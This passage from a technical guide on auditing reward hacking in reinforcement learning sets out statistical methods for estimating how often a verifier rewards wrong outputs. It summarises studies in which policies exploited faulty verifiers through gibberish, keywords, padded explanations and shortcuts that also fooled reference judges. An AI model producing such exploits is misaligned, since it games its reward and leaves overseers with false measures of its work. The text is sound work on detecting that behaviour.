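A flat flag rate is weak evidence of a clean run, because a new exploit doesn't change the flag rate if R flags it only as often as it flags correct answers. For example, if such an exploit raises φ from 2% to 4.5%, R's overall sensitivity drops to 46% but the flag rate stays at 8.8%.

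### Why a checker's error rates move with the policy

Better models tend to make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models judged one another's solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems without an answer key. The fall mentioned earlier comes from this study, where Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so differences in the problems don't explain the fall.

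Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the kind of error each model makes. Weak models contradict themselves or make visible errors, while strong models carry an early mistake consistently through a well-organised solution. A separate model judge confirmed that surface errors became rarer as the models improved.

When the judges rejected correct solutions to hard problems, it was often because they had tried to solve the problem themselves and got it wrong. A policy that improves during training may therefore raise f, because it solves problems that the judge can't. It may also lower s, because its mistakes are subtler.

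If s fell from 68% to 17% during a run, φ could rise from 2% to 8% without R raising any more true flags. A drop that large is probably too pessimistic for a judge that has the key, since it only needs to compare final answers. The study also compared different models, not checkpoints of one run. Gupta and Joshi treat drift in key-based checkers as a hypothesis that nobody has measured directly in reinforcement learning. They do cite a training run graded against medical rubrics. A weak judge was wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly marked as met at first and 65% later, while a strong judge did not get worse in this way.

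High agreement on an ordinary test set gives little protection against such shifts. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled outputs that one safety judge had marked as harmful, and other judges predicted those labels only slightly better than chance.

### Sampling the same problems at every checkpoint

A fixed problem set keeps changes in the training data, such as a curriculum that moves on to harder problems, from affecting comparisons between checkpoints. Before the run, the auditor picks perhaps 1,000 problems from the training pool. At every checkpoint, the policy answers each one eight times with the same prompt and temperature, and the same version of V scores the answers. Training problems are the better choice because memorisation of a wrong key shows up only on them. The auditor still needs the training logs to estimate what share of actual rewards went to wrong answers.

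Using the same problems also makes changes easier to detect. In the earlier audit of 8,000 clustered rollouts, the flag rate had a standard error of 0.78 points. The difference between two such audits on separate problems would have a standard error of 1.1 points, so a rise from 8.8% to 11% would be only two standard errors. If problem-level flag rates have a correlation of 0.7 between checkpoints, using the same problems cuts the standard error of the difference to 0.6 points. The bootstrap captures this reduction only if it resamples whole problems and keeps both checkpoints' outputs for each problem together.

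But the mix of accepted outputs can change even when the set of problems is fixed. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. Early in the run, V accepts six of eight outputs on each easy problem and one of eight on each hard one. Later, it accepts seven on each easy problem and four on each hard one. Throughout the run, R flags 7.5% of accepted outputs on the easy problems and 17% on the hard ones. The overall flag rate still rises from 8.9% to 11.0%, because the hard problems' share of accepted outputs grows from 14% to 36%.

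Reweighting removes this effect. The auditor computes the later flag rate within each group, then averages these rates using each group's share at the first checkpoint as its weight, which gives 8.9% again. The groups should depend only on things known before the run, such as answer form and the untrained policy's success rate, because groups based on current success would change as the policy improves.

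The same applies to α, because the wrong outputs that remain late in a run come from harder problems. Some problems will have no accepted outputs at the first checkpoint and therefore no baseline flag rate. These problems need a separate line in the results. Their later accepted outputs are worth reading closely, because GRPO gives a wrong output the largest advantage when it is the only one accepted in its group.

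### Rescoring a frozen bank of labelled outputs

R itself may also change. A company can update a model judge behind an API without notice, and a new version of a parsing library can change a rule-based checker. To detect this, the auditor keeps a fixed set of human-labeled outputs and runs the current R on it at every checkpoint, so any change in the results comes from R.

If a checker is deterministic, one changed verdict on the same output proves that the checker has changed. A model judge may give different verdicts on repeated calls, so the auditor needs to know how much its verdicts normally vary. The auditor can use the human labels to see which error rate has changed. If R used to flag 14 of 200 correct outputs in the bank and now flags 20, f has risen from 7% to 10% on those outputs, which is more than enough to explain a flag rate of 11%.

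Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turns this idea into a continuous monitor for language-model products. It works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, set aside a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors, and record the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones.
2. After every few new items, pick an anchor at random and have the current judge score it again.
3. Bet on whether the gap has changed. The bettor's wealth starts at 1, and after each anchor it is multiplied by 1 + stake × (baseline gap − new gap), where the stake depends only on past results. A second bettor takes the opposite side.
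4. Raise an alarm when either bettor's wealth passes a threshold.

If the judge hasn't changed, each multiplier averages 1, so neither bettor can expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a given bettor's wealth ever reaches 40 is then at most 1 in 40. With two bettors, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

A second process monitors the product for drops in quality. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of items after the quality alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes it to the product.

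Li tested the method by replacing one Gemini model with another as the judge. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new items, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on a dataset of assistant responses and in 50 of 60 on a dataset of summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 new items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The monitor never attributed the change to the product, but the new judge was more lenient, so the switch couldn't have triggered an alarm for falling quality.

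A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made the product look worse. The method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the responses and in all 120 on the summaries. However, the product really had got worse in half of those runs, and the rule is designed to return "judge" even then. An auditor who finds that the judge has changed should therefore investigate further, by running the new R on the stored outputs from earlier checkpoints and comparing all the checkpoints under that version. Where possible, it's simpler to use the same copy of an open-weight judge throughout.

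The frozen bank can't reveal a new exploit, because every output in it predates the exploit. If the policy learns a trick that R always misses, R will still flag 95% of the wrong outputs in the bank, since none of them uses the trick. The bank is useful for detecting a changed judge because nothing the policy learns can affect it. Newly labelled outputs can be added to the bank with their dates, but the original part should stay unchanged and its results should be reported separately.

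### Reusing old labels

If R's error rates stay the same, the Rogan–Gladen correction lets you label outputs once, at the first checkpoint, and use those labels for the rest of the run. Lee and colleagues compared it with four other estimators under that condition and found that the other four were biased. The table shows all five estimates for the later checkpoint, where R flags 11% of outputs, using only labels from the first checkpoint. The last two columns give the error in percentage points.

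| Estimator | Estimate of φ | Error if φ rose to 4.5% | Error if only f rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flag rate | 11.0% | +6.5 | +9.0 |
| Share wrong among the old labels | 2.0% | −2.5 | 0 |
| PPI with the old labels | 4.2% | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Old share wrong for each verdict, applied to the new verdicts | 2.5% | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen with the old s and f | 4.5% | 0 | +2.5 |

Each estimator gives the same answer whether exploits or f increased, because the flag rate is the only new information it could use. Rogan–Gladen is right only in the first case. Lee and colleagues consider constant error rates plausible because the same judge and prompt score both datasets. In a training run, an unchanged judge's error rates can still change because the policy's outputs have changed.

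Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates can make the comparison much less accurate. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 that excluded the true difference.

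The warning sign was the difference in s − f (Youden's J), which was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so the judge's error rates clearly differed between the two models. But the same problem appeared in mathematics, even though the two J values there were statistically compatible. The models were almost tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats similar J values as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates. PPI with separate labels for each model did best overall, although it overstated Gemma's lead on biology.

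Two checkpoints of one run are more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so the errors should usually be smaller. Their size depends on J. If f changes by Δf and the auditor keeps the old value, the estimate of φ is wrong by (1 − φ)Δf / (s − f). A rise in f from 7% to 9.3% causes an error of 2.5 points when s − f is 0.88, but about 12 points when s − f is 0.18.

### Testing whether the old calibration still holds

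Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose checking a judge's calibration on each new policy before relying on it. They fit the calibration on outputs from a base policy, learning to predict an expensive label from a cheap judge's score. For each new policy, they collect a small sample of expensive labels and test whether the average residual (label minus prediction) is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator either recalibrates or makes no claim about that policy's absolute score.

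They tested this on 4,961 chatbot prompts. The calibration held for three new policies and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose average residual was −0.31. The expensive labels came from GPT-5, not from people, so the experiment shows that the test can detect disagreement between two models, but not whether either model was right.

An exploit audit needs a finer test because a change of two or three points in φ is far smaller than a residual of −0.31. With 100 labels from the later checkpoint, the average residual would also have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a pass would be weak evidence.

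The residual also doesn't separate exploit growth from checker drift. With yes-or-no verdicts, the prediction is the old share of wrong outputs among those with the same verdict, which depends on φ. If φ rises to 4.5% while s and f stay constant, the old calibration predicts 2.5% and the average residual is 2 points. The test would then fail because of the exploit growth the auditor is trying to measure, even though R works exactly as before.

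The remedy is to test the error rates separately on newly labelled outputs. If R hasn't drifted, it should flag outputs that people call correct at the old rate f, and those they call wrong at the old rate s. If the labelled outputs are a random sample, the same labels also give an estimate of φ that needs no assumption about R. The labels then show whether φ grew, and the error rates show why the flag rate did or didn't change with it.

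| Frozen bank | Flag rate at the baseline mix | Fresh labels | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Rises | φ is higher | More exploits |
| Same | Rises | φ is the same, f is higher | Correct answers that R can't parse |
| Same | Flat or falling | φ is higher, s is lower | An exploit that R misses |
| Same | Flat, although the raw rate rises | φ is the same within each group | A changed mix of problems |
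| Different | Any | Wait until one version of R has rescored all checkpoints | A changed checker |

When several causes occur together, the auditor should put the estimates into the formula for the change in the flag rate and report how uncertain each part is.

### How many labels a comparison takes

To compare two checkpoints with true rates φ₁ and φ₂, an auditor who wants 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about

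n = 7.85 × [φ₁(1 − φ₁) + φ₂(1 − φ₂)] / (φ₂ − φ₁)²

random labels at each checkpoint. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level and the power. For 2% against 4.5%, n is about 785. The formula assumes independent outputs, so each label should come from a different problem.

Smaller samples often miss the change, with power of about 50% at 400 labels per checkpoint and 29% at 200. Smaller changes need many more labels, and telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800 per checkpoint. Detecting a change in f also takes a large sample, about 2,200 correct outputs per checkpoint to tell 7% from 9.3%, which is another reason to compare φ directly.

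Stratifying the labels by R's verdict helps more with some exploits than with others. In this example, an even split between flagged and unflagged outputs needs about 180 labels per checkpoint if R catches the new exploit as reliably as the old ones. If R flags the new exploit no more often than it flags correct answers, the same design needs about 630. An auditor should plan for the larger number, because only human labeling can reveal the exploits that R misses.

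### Looking repeatedly

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one comparison. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. That chance is somewhat lower when every checkpoint is compared with the same baseline, but still far above 5%.

Testing after every new item is worse. Li applied a common method, a z-test on a rolling window at the 5% level, to data in which nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on assistant responses and 67% of runs on summaries. A classical change detector, calibrated on drift-free data, kept false alarms to 8% on the responses but caught the real model change in only 8% of runs. The betting method had a 3% false alarm rate and caught the change in 97% of runs.

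If the auditor fixes the number of comparisons in advance, the simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level equally among them. For 20 comparisons, each test uses a level of 0.25%, and the number of labels needed per checkpoint rises from about 785 to 1,500.

Alternatively, the auditor can bet on the labels themselves. To test whether φ has risen from 2% to 4.5%, the auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 4.5/2 = 2.25 for each output that people label as wrong, and by 95.5/98 = 0.974 for each one they label as correct. If φ is 2% or lower, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor checks. With 13 wrong outputs among 300 labels, the wealth is about 23, which is above the alarm threshold of 20. If φ is 4.5%, an alarm takes about 280 labels on average.

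This seems to need far fewer than 785 labels per checkpoint, but it assumes that the baseline is exactly 2%. If 16 of 785 baseline labels are wrong, the 95% interval for φ extends to 3.3%. Betting against 3.3% instead of 2% raises the average number of labels to about 1,500. The method is therefore better for detecting large exploits quickly than for confirming small ones.

Old labels can also delay an alarm. After 300 labels at the original rate of 2%, the wealth has typically fallen to about 0.07, and later evidence must first make up that loss. The auditor can avoid this by starting a new bet at each checkpoint while letting the old ones continue. With 20 planned starts, each bet needs a threshold of 20 × 20 = 400 to keep the total false-alarm risk at 5%. If each bet compares 10% with a baseline of 3.3%, an exploit that makes 20% of accepted outputs wrong would still trigger an alarm after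 about 40 labels.

### A monitoring schedule

The following schedule is for a run with 20 planned checkpoints. The numbers are a starting point, and detecting smaller exploits will require more labels.

| When | What to do | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Fix the problem set, the groups, the frozen bank and the alarm rules. Label accepted outputs from the untrained policy. | 785, plus the bank |
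| Every 25 steps | Run R on the logged accepted outputs. Track the flag rate and the share with no verdict in each group. | None |
| Every checkpoint | Sample the fixed problems, rescore the whole bank, and update the bets with randomly chosen accepted outputs. | 100 |
| After an alarm, and at the end of the run | Compare φ with the baseline, and label rejected outputs to estimate α. | 785 accepted, 100 or more rejected |

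The automatic checks need to be frequent, because in one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments an exploit took over within about 50 steps. The 100 labels per checkpoint should be collected even when every automatic measure is flat, since nothing else in the schedule can detect an exploit that R misses. If an alarm leads to a comparison of φ, the comparison needs fresh labels, because the labels that set off the alarm contain more wrong outputs than usual and would overstate the increase.

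Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a verifier's two error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Fiedler adds that a report should state whether the compared models share a calibration and what sources of uncertainty the intervals cover. For an exploit audit, a useful record at each checkpoint contains:

- the versions and settings of V and R, the training steps covered, and the sampling temperature
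- the acceptance rate, the share of outputs with no verdict, and the flag rate, both raw and at the baseline mix
- the number of verdicts that changed in the frozen bank, separately for correct and wrong outputs
- the number of fresh labels, how the auditor chose them, and how many were "wrong" or "cannot tell"
- φ with its interval, and α where there are labels on rejected outputs
- s, f and s − f on the fresh labels, with intervals, and whether the estimate of φ uses these or older values
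- how many comparisons the auditor has made so far, the alarm rule, and every alarm, including those later put down to the checker.

When there are too few fresh labels to estimate s and f, the record should include the change in the flag rate and the remaining possible explanations. In the running example, it would show that the flag rate rose from 8.8% to 11%, that the frozen bank did not change, and that the rise could come from exploits, answers that R can't parse, or both.

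## Testing the estimate on runs where the truth is known

When a rising flag rate has several possible explanations, the auditor relies on the estimator to choose between them, so it makes sense to test the estimator first on outputs whose true labels are known. An easy test is to plant wrong outputs in a sample and check whether the estimator recovers their share. A harder test uses a training run in which an exact or trusted reference scored the policy's outputs alongside V.

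### Planting known errors

One person prepares the test, and another runs the estimator without seeing the labels:

1. Collect accepted outputs on problems whose answers a program can compute exactly, such as arithmetic or small counting problems. Sort them into correct and wrong.
2. If there are too few wrong ones, make more by editing the final answers of correct outputs. Run V on each edited output and keep only those it accepts, because an audit of accepted outputs never sees the rest.
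3. Draw samples in which 0%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the outputs are wrong.
4. Run the whole procedure on each sample, including the reference checkers, the correction and the interval. Where the procedure calls for a human label, reveal the stored one.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times at each rate. The average error is the bias, and the share of intervals that contain the planted rate is the coverage.

A measured coverage of 95% has a standard error of 0.7 points with 1,000 repeats and 2.2 points with 100, which is too large to tell 95% from 92%. Each repeat also needs a new calibration set. If every repeat uses the same 200 labelled correct outputs, they all share the same error in f, and one unlucky draw will make the method look biased.

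Problems with computable answers are often easier to check than the rest of the training set, so a second version of the test plants errors among ordinary accepted outputs from the run. An unknown share φ₀ of these outputs is already wrong. If planted errors make up a share p of the resulting set, the true error rate should rise to p + (1 − p)φ₀. For example, if φ₀ is 2% and p is 10%, the true rate becomes 11.8%, so the estimate should rise by 9.8 points. A rise of only 5 points would mean the estimator misses about half of the planted errors.

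### Adding an error that every checker misses

The auditor should then repeat the test with errors that no checker can detect. The simplest way is to give each planted output the checkers' verdicts on a randomly chosen correct output, so that planted and correct outputs have the same distribution of verdicts. A more realistic way is to replace some answer keys with wrong numbers and plant outputs that match them, although a checker that solves the problem independently may still detect these errors.

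The table shows how the Rogan–Gladen correction should perform when R has an s of 95% and an f of 7% on ordinary errors. The audit has an effective size of 1,700 outputs, and the calibration set has 40 wrong outputs and 3,200 correct ones, none of them from the blind spot. The coverage figures are normal approximations for a nominal 95% interval.

| Planted share | Average estimate, all errors ordinary | Average estimate, half invisible | Coverage, half invisible | Average estimate, all invisible | Coverage, all invisible |
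|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 91% | 0% | 79% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 25% | 0% | Below 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | Below 1% | 0% | Below 1% |

At a planted share of 1%, an estimator that detects none of the errors still has 79% coverage because its intervals are wide. Coverage at low rates is therefore a weak test on its own. The bias and the results at 5% and 10% are much more informative.

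The stratified human estimate should stay unbiased in every row, but its interval can still miss the true rate too often. If 1% of unanimous acceptances are wrong and the auditor labels 200 of them, about 13% of samples will contain no wrong outputs. If the auditor forgets to apply the zero-hit limit to those samples, the test will show low coverage.

### Why planted errors flatter the estimator

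An auditor can only plant errors that somebody has thought of, and probably chose the reference checkers with those errors in mind. But training can push the policy towards errors that both V and R miss. Planted errors also tend to be spread evenly over problems, while a real exploit may appear mostly on hard ones, making the outputs more clustered than in the test.

Even a list of realistic attacks can be a poor guide to what a policy will exploit. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested verifiers on 13 kinds of worthless answer to about 471 problems. A small reasoning model accepted 20.8% of the gibberish answers and 23.6% of the empty symbols. After fine-tuning for verification, it accepted 10.6% of the gibberish and 29.5% of the symbols. Neither version looks clearly safer on these two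 patterns, but in training the policy exploited only the fine-tuned one, using lone symbols and gibberish.

An estimator that fails on planted errors is not fit for use, but passing shows only that it can measure errors like the planted ones.

### Letting a policy find the error

A better test plants the error in V and lets the policy learn to exploit it. Egashira and colleagues did this with decimal arithmetic, where a program can compute every true answer. They trained on the faulty verifier's rewards while an exact checker recorded which answers were correct. An auditor could therefore hide the exact verdicts, run the estimator on the outputs, and then compare its estimate with those verdicts. A correct estimator should reproduce their results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Accuracy started at about 20%, and the final figures come from 500 new questions with 16 answers each.

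| Error in V | Final accuracy | What the estimator should report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | α and φ at zero |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | α flat at 20%, φ falling from about 44% to 4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | α rising to nearly 100%, φ ending at about 31% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | φ ending at up to about 36% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | φ ending at nearly 100% |

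The values of φ are calculated from the accuracy figures, and the last three rows assume that V ends up accepting nearly everything. The random-error run is a particularly good control because φ changes a lot without any exploitation. If the estimated α falls during that run, the estimator is wrongly counting better accuracy as an improvement in the verifier.

The tolerance exploit took over within about 50 steps, so an auditor who checked only every 100 steps would have missed its growth. Using exact comparison as R would have revealed the exploit without human labels, while an R with the same 10% tolerance would have flagged nothing. Human labeling would also have revealed it quickly, because once 31% of accepted outputs are wrong, a random sample of ten includes at least one wrong output about 98% of the time.

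Smaller changes are harder to detect, even with an exact checker. Egashira and colleagues computed α from the 256 outputs of each training step. At 69% accuracy, only about 79 of those outputs are wrong, so an α of 2% would produce one or two wrong acceptances per step. The auditor would have to pool many steps to distinguish 2% from 4%.

Policies did not exploit every planted error. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so its α stayed at 0% although V would have accepted every such output. The base models did not exploit the "python" error either when it occurred only half the time. These runs test whether the estimator reports exploits just because V has a loophole. They also show that a sample of planted "python" outputs would give a misleading estimate of the actual exploit rate.

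These results all come from simple mathematics where the checker only has to compare two decimals, which almost any reference checker can do. A realistic test would need either answer forms that checkers sometimes get wrong or deliberately weakened checkers.

### A trusted judge beside a mathematical run

In a more typical setup, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition-style problems with their hybrid verifier, which used Math-Verify for its rule-based checks. At each saved checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training problems, generated new answers and had GPT-4o score them. With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's reward at around iteration 450, and training later collapsed. The two rewards stayed close in the runs that used a rule-based verifier or the same verifier model without fine-tuning.

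With GPT-4o as the grader, the exploited run's best checkpoint averaged 59.9% over six benchmarks, compared with 58.4% for the rule-based run. These scores did not reveal the problem because reporting the best checkpoint hides a collapse that comes later.

The gap between two average rewards is also an incomplete measure of exploitation, because even if GPT-4o were always right, the gap would equal V's wrong acceptances minus its wrong rejections. Suppose 600 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and V accepts 540 of those and 60 of the wrong ones. Both average rewards are 60%, so the gap is zero, but φ is 10%. A split like the one at iteration 450 is good evidence of exploitation, but not seeing one is much weaker evidence that a run is clean.

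Keeping both V's and GPT-4o's verdicts for every output solves this problem and reduces noise. If they each score a separate set of 1,000 outputs and both average about 60%, the gap between their averages has a standard error of 2.2 points. The standard error falls to about 0.7 points if they score the same 1,000 outputs and disagree on 5%. GPT-4o's errors still need correcting, since even a small false-flag rate matters when φ is low.

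The auditor may not have needed GPT-4o for this exploit, though. The model half of the hybrid only accepted answers that Math-Verify had already rejected, so the training code had Math-Verify's verdict on every output and only needed to log which half had accepted it. In static tests, the model half typically added about three points of recall, so it would normally account for a few percent of acceptances. A surge of gibberish would have raised that share at the step where it began, and the auditor could have found the cause by reading 20 of the outputs.

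A latent-class model with several reasoning judges would have been riskier, since the judges may accept the same strings. The method would probably have worked if the panel had included a rule-based checker, but nobody has tested it on this run.

### Exact references outside mathematics

An exact reference can also show exploitation that leaves the final decision correct. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. The policy was a program with 124,416 possible inputs, so they could compute exactly which features of a request had determined the decision. They scored every rollout against this oracle, but took the training reward from a weaker verifier.

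One such verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three mattered. On 96 held-out cases, the verifier's final score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871.

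The scores in this experiment are graded, so φ requires a cutoff for what counts as wrong, and the yes-or-no form of the Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't apply. Prediction-powered inference can estimate the average true score without a cutoff by correcting the verifier's score with a random sample of exact ones. The true score fell by only 0.064, and the starting score alone had a standard error of 0.020, so 96 cases are barely enough to detect the drop. The number of cited features gave a much earlier signal and required no labelling. It moved outside the range of the other runs within the first third of the 150 steps.

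Arunkumar and colleagues also compared the weakened verifiers with the oracle before training. On constructed explanations, the padded-citation verifier preferred the worse of two texts 20.8% of the time. Training on this verifier gave a lower true score than training on the exact reward in all ten replications, and the difference exceeded two standard errors in seven. The size of the loss did not replicate. A test before training may therefore predict that a verifier will lower the true score, but it shouldn't supply a numerical correction for a later run.

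In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) built an exact check for a different shortcut. In their logic task, the model sees a set of trains and must find a rule for which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The weaker verifier checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains passes. The stronger verifier renames all the trains and cars before checking the same answer, so a list of names fails but a real rule still passes.

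They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. With the weaker verifier, the two scores agreed until about step 250, then diverged to a gap of roughly 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero with the stronger verifier. If every output scored either 0 or 10, a 3.5-point gap would mean that 35% of all outputs were rewarded shortcuts.

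An auditor could have detected this soon after it began. Suppose the gap grew steadily from step 250, the verifier accepted half of all outputs, and φ was 2% before then. At step 275, φ would be about 7%, and comparing it with the baseline would take about 270 random labels at each checkpoint. At step 300, φ would be about 14%, and 80 labels would be enough. A panel of checkers that tested only the train labels would have missed the shortcut no matter how many checkers it had.

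The shortcuts may also be concentrated on hard problems. Helff and colleagues compared Olmo 3 32B with Olmo 3.1 32B, which had received more reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 produced no shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, and Olmo 3.1 produced 13, about 3% of its accepted answers. In the hardest quarter of the tasks, Olmo 3.1 produced 7 shortcuts and only about 5 genuine solutions. A random sample of accepted answers will include very few from those tasks, which is a strong reason to stratify the audit by difficulty.

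### A run in which exploitation did not grow

Zhang's code experiments are a useful control because a leaky verifier rewarded many wrong programs, yet the problem did not visibly grow. After the 400-step runs, he trained two model families for 800 steps, with three runs per family under each of two test suites. He tracked how often every accepted program in a group failed the more extensive tests. The slope of this rate was close to zero in both families, at −0.009 and −0.008 percentage points per 100 steps.

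The DeepSeek result is stronger than the Llama result. For the DeepSeek model, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.43 points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the run. For the Llama model, the increase had to be 1.0 point per 100 steps to give the same chance of detection, and the study would have missed a rise of about four points over the run 63% of the time. An estimator that reports rapid growth on the DeepSeek runs is probably wrong, but the Llama runs can't show whether a small reported increase is real.

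The trend again depends on which rate is used. Among rewarded Llama programs, the share that failed the extensive tests showed no clear trend. As a share of all outputs, rewarded programs that failed those tests rose by 0.155 points per 100 steps under one estimator, but another estimator's interval for this trend just included zero. Zhang attributes the rise to the early part of training, when the model was also passing more tests legitimately.

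In an analysis of the 400-step runs, Zhang estimated that about 7% of rewarded programs were wrong and that any rise in this share was at most about one percentage point. An auditor relying only on human labels of randomly sampled programs would need about 11,000 labels at each checkpoint to distinguish 7% from 8%. Zhang's adjudication rules made that much labeling unnecessary, but they don't cover wrong programs that passed both suites. The runs are therefore a better test of the estimated trend than of the total φ.

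### When the reference is a panel of judges

Without an exact reference, researchers often use stronger judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, where the reward depends on how many criteria in a written rubric the answer meets. A panel of three frontier models from different families served as the reference. Before training, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 76–82% of verdicts, and the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

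The study measured how often the panel rejected criteria that the training verifier had newly credited. Under the weak medical judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65%, the increase that Gupta and Joshi cite. Under the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. So even with 92% initial agreement, about a fifth of the new credits were probably wrong.

A mathematical audit could also focus on new acceptances. Suppose V accepts 400 of 1,000 outputs at the first checkpoint, with a φ of 2%, and 600 at a later one, with a φ of 4.5%. If the original 400 haven't changed, 19 of the 200 new acceptances are wrong, or 9.5%. Distinguishing 9.5% from 2% takes about 150 labels per group, compared with 785 per checkpoint for the overall rates. But this method misses exploits that replace correct answers on problems the policy could already solve. New acceptances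 also tend to contain more of V's mistakes than old ones, so the trend in their error rate is more informative than its level.

A panel can't correct a badly chosen target either. Gupta and Joshi report that, even with the strong verifier, judges working without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Similarly, in mathematics, φ for final answers can stay at zero while the reasoning gets worse.

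A policy can also learn to exploit the reference judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the "gold-standard" judge for open-ended tasks, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and trained policies against those smaller judges. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with non-reasoning judges exploited them at every judge size. Policies trained with reasoning judges produced outputs that also fooled the gold judge and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

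The usual comparison between V and R would have shown no problem here, because R was making the same mistakes as V. Corrections based on R's old error rates would not have revealed those mistakes, and rescoring a frozen bank would have shown no change in R. Fresh human labels would have had a good chance of revealing them. If 10% of accepted outputs were wrong and R accepted all of them, a random sample of 30 accepted outputs would include at least one wrong output 96% of the time. A model that supplied the labels for training V should therefore never be the only reference checker in an audit.

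In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), again outside mathematics, Gupta and Joshi added known biases to a judge and trained policies against it. They report that the policies exploited six of the eight biases, starting between step 68 and step 478, and never exploited the other two. An auditing agent that knew nothing about the judge flagged all six exploited runs. That is encouraging, but six out of six is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%. Because the starting times varied so widely, finding no exploitation at step 200 is also weak evidence that there will be none at step 500.

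### The missing test of latent-class correction

None of these experiments tested a latent-class estimate of φ. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, say the methods they review for combining judges are untested inside reinforcement learning. This suggests that no published study has shown that latent-class correction can track exploitation in a mathematical training run.

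The arithmetic set-up from Egashira and colleagues would make a direct test fairly easy. An auditor could train with the 10% tolerance, hide the exact verdicts and apply three imperfect reference checkers to the accepted outputs. In one version, the checkers would have unrelated faults, and the estimate should rise with the true φ. In a second, all three would have V's tolerance, and the estimate should stay near zero while φ rises to about 31%. In a third, only two would have the tolerance, which would show how much a single independent checker helps. Each version needs several random seeds, since the true φ may vary between runs.

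The "python" run would test a different weakness, the rule for excluding the swapped latent-class solution. Nearly all the accepted outputs in that run were wrong at the end, so an auditor who chose the solution with φ below 50% would choose the swapped one. If the true φ were 99%, the estimate would be 1%, and the auditor would report the collapsed run as almost clean. Requiring each checker's s to exceed its f would select the right solution, provided the checkers still flag wrong outputs more often than correct ones.
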